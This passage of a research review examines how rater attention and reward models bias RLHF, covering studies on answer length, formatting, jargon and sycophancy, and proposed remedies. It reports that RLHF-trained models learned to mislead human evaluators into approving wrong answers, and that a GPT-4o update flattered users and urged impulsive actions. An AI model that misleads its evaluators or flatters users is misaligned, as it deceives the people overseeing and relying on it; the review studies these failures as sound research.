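Length is a convenient cue because a rater can see it before reading. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it affects people's trust. Language models explained their answers at three lengths and with three levels of stated certainty. About 60 people took part in each of three experiments, two with difficult multiple-choice questions and one with trivia. They saw the question and the explanation, and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct.

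Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but the answers were no more accurate and people were no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Because the researchers controlled the length, this is good evidence that people treat length as a sign of correctness. The finding applies best to people judging unfamiliar subjects, since most participants had no expertise and could rely on little except the explanation.

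Providing an explanation at all can have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made them rely more on the model, whether it was right or wrong. When the model explained a wrong answer, people answered correctly only 17% of the time, less often than when it gave a wrong answer without an explanation.

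*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the relationship between an answer's length and how easy it is to check is more complicated than "shorter is easier", which these results might suggest. The researchers asked 24 professionals to judge whether a language model's worked answers to 15 logic problems were correct. The problems included questions such as whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. In seven of the answers, the researchers had reversed the conclusion without changing the reasoning above it. They then divided the answers into thirds by length.

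| Length of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 25% |
| Medium | 81% | 54% |
| Long | 80% | 31% |

People accepted about three quarters of the wrong short answers and a slightly smaller share of the right ones, so they showed no ability to tell them apart. They did only a little better with long answers. Random guessing would have led them to reject half of the wrong answers at any length, so they evidently weren't guessing and started from a tendency to accept what the model had written. This tendency is a simple example of what Xing calls a default term.

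The researchers suggest that medium-length answers may give readers enough reasoning to work with without overwhelming them. The evidence for this is weak, because they measured the length of the model's answers but didn't vary it. With seven wrong answers spread over three groups, each percentage in the last column is based on only two or three problems, so one unusually easy problem could account for the peak in the middle. The statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty between problems, but it had very few problems to estimate them from. Longer answers also took longer to read, so fatigue could have affected the results.

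The evidence that people missed many reversed conclusions is stronger than the evidence for an effect of length. Participants could have spotted the contradiction from the text alone, which was at most 150 words long. Some did, including one who wrote that the reasoning seemed fine until "a switch at the end", but many others accepted the conclusion. People who stop reading carefully near the end, as those in PreferRead tended to, would be especially likely to miss such an error.

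### Errors under a time limit

People miss many errors even when their whole task is to look for them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with the source text. Human reviewers judged possible errors proposed by a language model and found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries, about a quarter. The earlier annotators had missed these even though they had the source text to check against.

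Training a system on human approval may also make the errors that raters miss more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how well people judged a model's outputs before and after such training, using two tasks for which the researchers knew the correct answers.

In the first, 35 evaluators experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text). The model chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Each group judged outputs for 250 problems, and nobody saw the same problem twice or knew whether an output came from before or after training.

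Wen and colleagues used two rewards for the questions, one from a model of people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from a model of Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of the programs to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded a program for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on such tests.

To compare like with like, they calculated how often people approved wrong outputs using only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training:

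| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The first row shows a rise of 24.1 percentage points and the last a rise of 18.3. With the first reward, evaluators misjudged 42.9% of all answers before training and 58.5% after, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

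Differences in values can't explain these mistakes. The evaluators had to judge whether an output was correct, not whether they liked it, and they earned more when they were right. The bonus probably made them look more closely. *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* reports that participants in eye-tracking studies of consumer decisions used up to 20% more of the available information when their choices had real consequences.

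The design doesn't show how much of the rise began with the people who supplied the original judgments, because each system trained against a proxy for human approval that could have added its own errors. The new evaluators' errors do show that the outputs misled people as well as the reward model. Unlike the studies of tone and length, the experiment changed the whole output at once, so the error rates alone don't show which features the evaluators relied on.

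It also doesn't show whether more time would have helped, because Wen and colleagues kept the time limits fixed. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) offers weak evidence that it might not. In that study, people checked factual claims with various kinds of assistance, and the time they took had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.099). Among people who relied on a language model's explanations, longer checks went with lower accuracy (−0.54). But hard claims probably take longer to check and also produce more mistakes, which could hide a benefit from extra time. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to give different raters different amounts of time for the same claims.

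## What preference datasets and deployed systems show

Wen and colleagues knew which outputs were wrong, so they could count how many of the wrong ones people approved. Preference datasets seldom record which answers are correct or how the rater made each choice. Researchers can still find which features of an answer predict that people will choose it, then compare people's choices with the scores of a reward model trained on such labels. If the model gives a feature more weight than people do, its bias can't have come from the raters alone.

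### Features that predict people's choices

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to find features in preference data, whereas most studies start from a feature the researchers already suspect, such as length. They turn each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using 32 features, only about four of which are active for a typical pair.

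The features have no names at this stage, so a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and Movva and colleagues drop the feature if the description doesn't fit. They then estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when length stays the same. An earlier method with a similar aim, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), relies on prompting a language model to propose principles behind the choices. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as that method.

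The analysis covered seven datasets, including votes from Chatbot Arena, upvotes from Reddit, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For two others, PRISM and Community Alignment, researchers asked people to start conversations about values.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
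| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Raters generally favored direct answers and structured layout across the datasets, but many other preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Many developers mix several datasets, so they may be averaging contradictory labels.

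The sustainability result shows how a reward model can learn the wrong lesson from sensible labels. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability generally had nothing to do with the question, so the annotators may have been right to mark down an irrelevant digression. A learner might instead conclude that the annotators dislike environmentalism, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The reward model would be wrong to apply the same penalty when the question is about sustainability.

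The penalty for refusals has a different cause. Voters on Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own requests, so they can hardly overlook a refusal. Movva and colleagues found that many of these refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests, and that the winning answer was often unsafe. The voters wanted something that a developer would not want to provide, and reading the answers more closely would not remove this difference in values or criteria.

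The reward model learned this preference. Movva and colleagues trained one on the Arena votes and tested it on the safety questions from RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It was right 8.9% of the time, when random guessing would have scored 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no clear change on the other parts of the test. Since only the labels had changed, this is good evidence that voters caused most of this bias.

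The method is much less informative about what raters overlook. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because their numerical representation of a text is unlikely to capture whether the text is correct. If they analyzed the clarity rater from the opening example, they would find a preference for clarity but learn nothing about whether the rater considered correctness. They would get the same result for a rater who checked every fact if the features couldn't represent those checks.

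The features also leave a good part of people's choices unexplained. They predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, while a trained reward model scored 0.766, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. This is some evidence that people noticed the features. But Movva and colleagues caution that they can't be sure any feature caused a choice, and point out that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the choice.

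### Length and layout in Chatbot Arena

Researchers have suspected answer length of distorting rewards for longer than any other feature. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that rewards rose during training largely because answers got longer. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement. Length became the usual first check on a reward model because of this finding, but the study doesn't establish whether raters had mistaken length for quality.

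The team behind Chatbot Arena tried to separate the two in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They added style to the Bradley–Terry model that produces the leaderboard:

log odds of A over B = (score of A's model − score of B's model) + sum of (style weight × style difference)

To calculate the style difference for length, LMSYS first divided the gap between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. A 20-token gap gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalized each feature to make the weights comparable.

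| Feature | Weight with all four features | Weight without length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

When two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage in normalized length gives the longer one a 56% chance of winning. Layout matters much less once the model includes length, and the weight on lists falls by almost three quarters. This is presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer, so lists had been getting credit for length. A reward model can similarly overweight any feature that accompanies what raters actually reward.

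Adjusting the leaderboard for style lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

These small weights on layout seem to conflict with the 19-point advantage that Movva and colleagues found for formatted answers on the same platform. Part of the reason may be that LMSYS gives every language model its own score. If strong models use more formatting, their scores will include some of the advantage that would otherwise be attributed to layout. Movva and colleagues adjust only for length, so some of their 19 points could come from the quality of strong models rather than from formatting. They also left out questions with correct answers, where voters probably care less about layout.

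Neither analysis shows that voters were fooled. LMSYS notes that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, in which case voters who reward the longer answer are right. Arena, as the platform was later renamed, ran into the same difficulty when it extended the analysis to tone, because users may have asked for a cheerful or insulting answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask the chatbot to "roast" them.

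Layout can be a matter of taste as well. Annotators in Community Alignment differed more over paragraphs versus bulleted lists than over any other feature. Most preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A single reward fitted to everyone's labels favors lists, which is wrong for these people even if every annotator read every word.

### Rewriting answers to isolate one feature

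In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) changed the answers themselves rather than relying on differences already in the datasets. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote those versions to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions, rather than a rewritten answer with the original, keeps side effects of rewriting from being mistaken for effects of the feature.

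Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because most of those questions required knowledge of research on language processing. They then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork collection, and used three commercial language models as judges.

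| Feature | People who preferred the exaggerated version | Reward models that did |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

People generally disliked padding and jargon, but the reward models favoured padding and were almost neutral about jargon. The models also preferred the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than the human judges did. The exception was structure, which both people and the models strongly preferred. On average across the five features, the models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

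Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated how the five features correlated with people's choices and with a reward model's. A correlation of +1 would mean that the answer with more of a feature always won, and 0 would mean no relationship. The average across the features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model.

In 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork training data, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Labels like these could teach a reward model to favour lists and, more weakly, jargon.

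But the comparison is evidence against blaming raters alone. A reward model that had simply copied people's judgments should have shared their mild dislike of these features. Instead, the model's scores favored them on average.

The gap between −0.12 and +0.36 might reflect a difference in how carefully the two groups of raters worked. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their crowd workers to pay close attention to content and formatting, made them justify each choice, and let nobody judge more than three pairs per feature. The people who produced the training labels may have been more hurried. If so, the reward models might have accurately reproduced careless judgments.

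The training data make it unlikely that hurried raters explain the results for length, sycophancy and vagueness. The training labels correlated with these features about as much as the careful judgments did, yet the reward models favored length and vagueness much more strongly. Structure correlated more strongly with the careful judgments than with the training labels.

Jargon is the only feature that fits the objection, because the training labels slightly favoured it and the careful judges clearly rejected it. The earlier raters may have taken technical language as a sign of expertise without checking whether it helped. Alternatively, jargon may accompany better information in ordinary answers, whereas the rewriting added only jargon. The data can't separate these explanations.

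It is also unclear how many of the training labels came from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human, but Skywork combines several datasets made in different ways. If language models supplied some of the labels, even the 65.5% figure does not measure human raters alone.

Some rewrites also changed more than the feature they were meant to change. In the paper's example of a longer answer, "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification", so people who rejected it may have disliked the stilted wording more than the length. In an example of vagueness, the specific answer is ordinary prose and the vague one is a series of points with headings. The reward models strongly favoured structure, so the headings may explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness. The percentages are also uncertain because there were only 100 pairs per feature, though the differences for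 length and jargon are too large to be just chance.

The commercial language models preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The four reward models preferred it no more often than people did. Developers who replace raters with a language model may therefore remove one bias but introduce another, a preference for sycophancy.

### How a small skew in labels can grow

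A reward model can acquire a bias that no rater had. Suppose raters judge only by correctness and are always right. Suppose also that when only one of two answers has a list, that answer is correct 65.5% of the time, perhaps because careful writers use more lists. A reward model that can detect lists but not correctness can then learn to score answers with lists higher.

The best weight this model can give lists is 0.64, because log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64. If two answers are equally correct and differ only in layout, the raters would have no preference, but the model always scores the answer with the list higher. This is the reverse of the clarity rater's case, because here the raters consider correctness and the learner doesn't detect it.

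The example also shows that the percentages for models can exaggerate how strongly a reward model favours a feature. A model that scores lists only slightly higher will still favour them in every otherwise equal pair, because comparing two fixed scores involves no random error. People with an equally slight preference would often choose the other answer. This difference can't explain the result for length, where people mostly chose the shorter version and the models mostly chose the longer one.

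*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026), a study of reward models trained on HH-RLHF, reports that features such as length and refusals have weak effects separately but influence what the models learn through their interactions. Checking features one at a time could miss this influence.

Training a language model against the reward can then enlarge the bias further. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the arithmetic. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Let λ be the strength of that penalty. If the bias adds Δr to the reward of one answer relative to another, then ideal training multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer by

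e^(Δr/λ)

Suppose two styles of answer are equally good and equally common before training. This is how often the trained system would use the favoured style:

| Labels that favour the style | Difference in reward, Δr | Use of the style when λ = 1 | Use of the style when λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 77% |
| 54.4% | 0.18 | 54.4% | 85% |
| 65.5% | 0.64 | 65.5% | 99.8% |

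With a penalty of 1, the system reproduces the proportions in the labels, but a weaker penalty exaggerates slight majorities. A style that raters prefer in 53% of comparisons then appears in 77% of the system's answers, and the 65.5% preference for lists removes plain prose almost completely. A rater who likes lists a little more than paragraphs may still not want them in nearly every answer.

These results apply when training reaches its ideal end point and only two styles are available. In actual systems, training stops before that point and other rewards pull against the bias. The formula is also the same whether the bias begins with raters or the reward model adds it, so designers can't tell from an exaggerated style in a finished system which of the two to fix.

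### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often answer when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They therefore dispute an assumption behind the analyses so far, that each label is a judgment the rater would stand by.

Some raters in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets with 100-point scales, scored the same or very similar material more than once. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. If a difference of at least 15 points counts as inconsistent, these raters were inconsistent on 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

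Ghafouri and colleagues found that such inconsistencies were systematic, so more labels would not average them out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

This shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that the remaining raters were right. Consistency may partly depend on how people use the scale. Someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves, which could explain some of the link between consistency and high scores. Removing raters at random would also overturn some close majorities, so inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6%.

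The result's implications for reward models trained on comparisons are even less clear. A rater who scores every prompt 13 points lower than another rater still ranks the prompts in the same order, so a difference in leniency alone would cancel out of a comparison, but inconsistency that depends on the wording would not. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model.

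They also consider whether their findings just reflect inattention. They report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and judged clear cases consistently, and that they varied with wording and content. This makes general carelessness a poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out the selective attention that matters here, since a rater can pass every check and still base a judgment on a few striking words.

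In Ghafouri and colleagues' most extreme example, one person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for the same thing phrased as maximizing power output. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a preference constructed from surface wording. The rater might equally have had a firm objection to sabotaging reactors and failed to recognize the second request as sabotage. Either explanation would produce the same scores, but only under the second did the rater have a stable value to learn.

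Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that prolonged stress, for instance from reading about violence or self-harm for weeks, may also shift raters' judgments, leading them to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fifth of labels came from raters in this state, and it made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such answers, the overall preference for those answers would rise from 50% to 53%, as in the second row of the table above.

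Shared working conditions would make the shift harder to spot. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200 and judgments within each group had a correlation of 0.1, their labels would be only about as precise as those of 48 independent raters. The average shift would still be three points, and raters in the same state could agree on the shifted judgments.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data yet. They offer a hypothesis, predictions and a plan for a pilot study, and they say their numbers are illustrative. Most of the evidence they cite about stress comes from content moderation, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot answers. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing it would require records that only AI companies and their contractors have.

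The planned pilot wouldn't fill this gap. It would give 200 prompts to three versions of one open model, saved at successive stages of training, to test whether how quickly and strongly they validate a user's feelings can be measured reliably. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the new comparisons used in training that model, so a change in its emotional style could come from an AI judge rather than from tired or distressed raters.

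### The flattering GPT-4o update

The best-known deployed case involves users' ratings. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

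OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and so probably amplified the problem.

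Besides using thumbs ratings, OpenAI's update changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change might have contributed to the problem, but the company gives no figures for their separate effects. It also doesn't describe a test that removed only the ratings, which would show how much they mattered.

Users' approval also helped the update get through testing. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. However, none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company decided to trust the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

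OpenAI's account supports the claim that rewarding people's immediate approval can make a model too agreeable. It contains nothing about what users read, noticed or ignored when they gave feedback, so any explanation based on their attention is an inference.

Someone who describes a plan to leave a secure job and gets an enthusiastic reply might give it a thumbs-up for different reasons. They might enjoy the encouragement while knowing that it is flattery. They might take the confident praise as a sign that the plan is sound and skip the reasoning, like a rater who relies on a surface feature. Or they might read the reply carefully but have no way of knowing until months later that the advice is bad. Paying more attention to the reply would change the rating only in the second case.

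OpenAI's first explanation fits the third person best. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company as saying that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This resembles the problem Lang and colleagues analysed, in which raters judge an outcome they can't yet see. Rating a single reply has another weakness, because the user may never see the more critical answer the model could have given.

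In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, crowd workers chose sycophantic answers only about half the time. But those workers were reading replies to opinions that a language model had written for the study, whereas ChatGPT's users were receiving praise for their own ideas. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an earlier analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People may be better at resisting flattery aimed at someone else. If so, the choices of paid raters who judge strangers' conversations would understate how strongly users' own ratings reward flattery.

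## Trials of remedies

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. Researchers have tried more general remedies, which either correct the labels after people give them or change how people judge. Trying a remedy also tests whether the supposed cause of a bias is right. If the bias comes from the reward model, retraining that model should remove it. If raters never noticed a feature, the missing judgment has to come from another source.

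### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as a judge of the raters. The judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The learner then gives the choice a weight of

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

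The weight is one half when D equals θ, and k sets how sharply it falls as D rises. The learner gets the weight from the judge and uses it as an attention multiplier, so a choice with a weight near zero hardly affects the learned reward.

The weight depends on both the question and the rater's answer. In a well-known problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most of them think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who avoids this mistake keeps a high weight, even though the question often leads to it.

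No raters took part in the trial. Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions designed to trigger such biases, and simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a language model against it. These are the results for the larger collection:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Simulated labels, fixed weights | about 1.7% |
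| Simulated labels, weights set by the judge | 67.6% |

With three biased labels for every correct one, the learner favours the correct answer only if a correct label has more than three times the weight of a biased one. The method therefore needs some correct labels and a judge that can recognize them. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified at least 85% of the time, accuracy was more than 80 points higher than with fixed weights. For the four types where the judge did little better than guessing, accuracy was at most one point higher. A judge that can identify the biased answer could also label the pairs itself, so a stricter test would compare the method with training directly on the judge's verdicts.

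Giving comparisons less weight can't restore a feature that nobody attended to. Suppose the designers find that the clarity rater's comparisons between P and Q are misleading, and give them no weight. The rater still prefers P to S with log odds of 1, so the learned weight on clarity is 1. The rater still splits evenly between Q and S, so the learned weight on correctness is 0, and the learned reward is unchanged.

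A judge that checked facts could do better by discounting only the choices of S over Q, which would raise the weight on correctness. But the information from those checks would come from the judge, since the rater's choices contain none of it.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks being paternalistic, but argue that they let it do so only where psychologists have long shown people to be less rational. Mistakes are easier to identify in the Linda problem, which has a right answer, than in a preference for an encouraging reply.

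### Separating a declared feature from quality

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, ask designers to name the feature that should not count. They modify direct preference optimization by adding a bias term to the raters' choices:

log odds of A over B = (reward of A − reward of B) + bias × (feature in A − feature in B)

The feature might be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The bias can be a single number for everyone or a separate number for each rater. Because the bias term accounts for some of the choices, the language model can fit them without learning to favour the feature.

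Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 68% of the time, which is a log odds of 0.75. The learner could attribute all 0.75 to bias, attribute it all to the true value of length, or divide it between the two. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes alone don't show which explanation is right. With enough shared comparisons, the votes show how much more biased one rater is than another, but not how biased they all are. In practice, training starts from a neutral language model and puts most of the shared tendency into the bias term. Designers can also set a target for how often the favored feature should appear, which Ferrara and colleagues call a normative decision that the labels don't determine.

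They first tested the method on 60 simulated raters who favoured answers signed with certain kinds of names. Ordinary training raised the share of favoured names from about half to between 96% and 99%, and the bias term removed 81% to 95% of this shift. They then used 30,847 judgments by 227 real annotators. The following results are for the smaller of two language models, with length as the declared feature:

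| Training | Average answer length | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 tokens | – |
| Ordinary preference optimization | 384 tokens | 0.126 |
| With one shared bias term | 341 tokens | 0.019 |
| With an existing length penalty | 311 tokens | −0.040 |

The prediction gap is how much better the trained model predicts annotators' choices when two answers differ clearly in length than when they don't. A large positive gap suggests that the model has learned annotators' preference for length. The bias term removed about half of the added length and most of the gap. The length penalty removed more length, but the gap became negative, which suggests that the penalty made the model favour short answers. The remaining added length isn't necessarily a fault, since a longer answer may be better.

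A reward model, not people, judged the finished systems. Its scores for the larger language model rose with answer length, so they can't show whether the shorter answers were as good.

Removing a surface feature also doesn't restore the quality it stood for. The rater who judges correctness by tone scores answers by clarity plus three times confidence. If the designers declare confidence a bias, its weight of 3 moves into the bias term, leaving a reward that depends only on clarity and still gives correctness a weight of zero.

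### Retraining on rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose measurements suggested that reward models add biases of their own, tried to correct the models with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a feature such as jargon, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the originally chosen answer labeled as better. Training on many such pairs should stop a model from treating the feature as a sign of quality.

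On average, the share of test pairs on which the models contradicted the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0, and scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed. But the results varied by feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
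|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

In the last two rows, the designers corrected a bias that wasn't there. The reward models hadn't favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so penalizing these features moved the models further from people's preferences. Nobody checked with raters whether the new labels were right. Padding a rejected answer is unlikely to improve it, but adding a list might, because people often like lists.

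The improvements for vagueness and jargon support the diagnosis that the reward models had learned something their raters didn't want. Designers could fix much of this without collecting new judgments. But the method would not help with the clarity rater's problem, because it measures success by agreement with people. If most people overlooked an error, a model would score better by missing it too.

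### Adding gaze to the reward model

Gaze recordings can show which parts of an answer a rater skipped, so they might seem a more direct remedy. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, give a reward model reading-time data along with the text. Readers take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at, usually more on the right in English. The method therefore spreads each word's reading time over its neighbours and learns how far to spread it in each direction.

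This method predicted preferences more accurately than an earlier one that assigned all the reading time to the word itself. Accuracy rose from 68.4% to 74.7% in one setting, and from 59.5% to 62.6% and from 65.7% to 74.2% on two other datasets.

But the reading times came from a separate model that predicted them from the text, not from recordings of the raters' eyes, so two raters who read an answer very differently would get the same predicted gaze. The largest improvement was on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system supplied the preferences. Since the method had no human raters' attention to capture there, the gain probably came from a more useful representation of the text.

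Real recordings would help designers find comparisons in which the rater never reached the decisive passage, and designers could then ask for those comparisons again. Using the recordings only to predict choices more accurately would reproduce the rater's omissions, because the best possible prediction of the clarity rater's choices leaves out correctness.

### When one bias replaces another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) object to corrections that target a single surface feature, because removing one from a reward may lead training to exploit another.

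Suppose a language model has two equally good styles, long and hedged or short and confident, and uses each half the time. The reward model gives one point for length and one for confidence, so both styles score the same. If the designers remove the point for length, the short, confident style scores one point higher, and training makes the language model answer confidently more often even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. With a penalty weight of 1 for moving away from the original language model, ideal training raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 73%. With a weight of 0.1, the share rises to almost 100%.

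Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small Llama model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, running each version four times.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The model's confidence also became less reliable for predicting whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and there was no clear change in sycophancy. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less certain that the damage came from a shift towards confidence. The rise in confidence was small, and shorter answers may have been less accurate because they left less room to work out the answer.

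Designers often check a correction by testing the new reward model on a fixed set of answers. In the example with two styles, removing the point for length makes the system more confident because the language model's short answers are confident. If those answers were hedged, the system would not become more confident, but the test would give the same result. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the testers know every answer's true reward.

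They recommend training a system on the corrected reward, then measuring the quality of its outputs and other features, including confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to confirm a clean success. One method they retested appeared to succeed overall, with the correlation between reward and length falling from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now gave shorter ones higher scores on one of the two test sets.

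*BA-DPO* offers more evidence for the objection and a partial reply to it. At its published strength, the existing length penalty cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting to 70%, from 62% under ordinary training. Ferrara and colleagues argue that declaring a feature avoids this kind of substitution. But when they declared only one of the two biases they had planted, the other remained and the declared one was only partly removed. They also didn't measure whether their shorter answers had become more confident.

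Substitution would be expected if surface features stand in for a quality that the reward doesn't capture. Removing the reward for length doesn't add one for correctness, so training can reinforce another surface feature instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested corrected reward models on fixed pairs and a benchmark, so their results can't rule this out. Horter and colleagues checked the trained system's answers, which would reveal any substitution that made them less accurate.

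### Teaching raters to judge as the learner assumes

A learner can also misinterpret the choices of raters who notice everything, if the raters compare options by a different measure from the one the learner assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to remove this mismatch by changing how people judge. Their participants watched pairs of short clips from a delivery game and chose the better clip in each pair.

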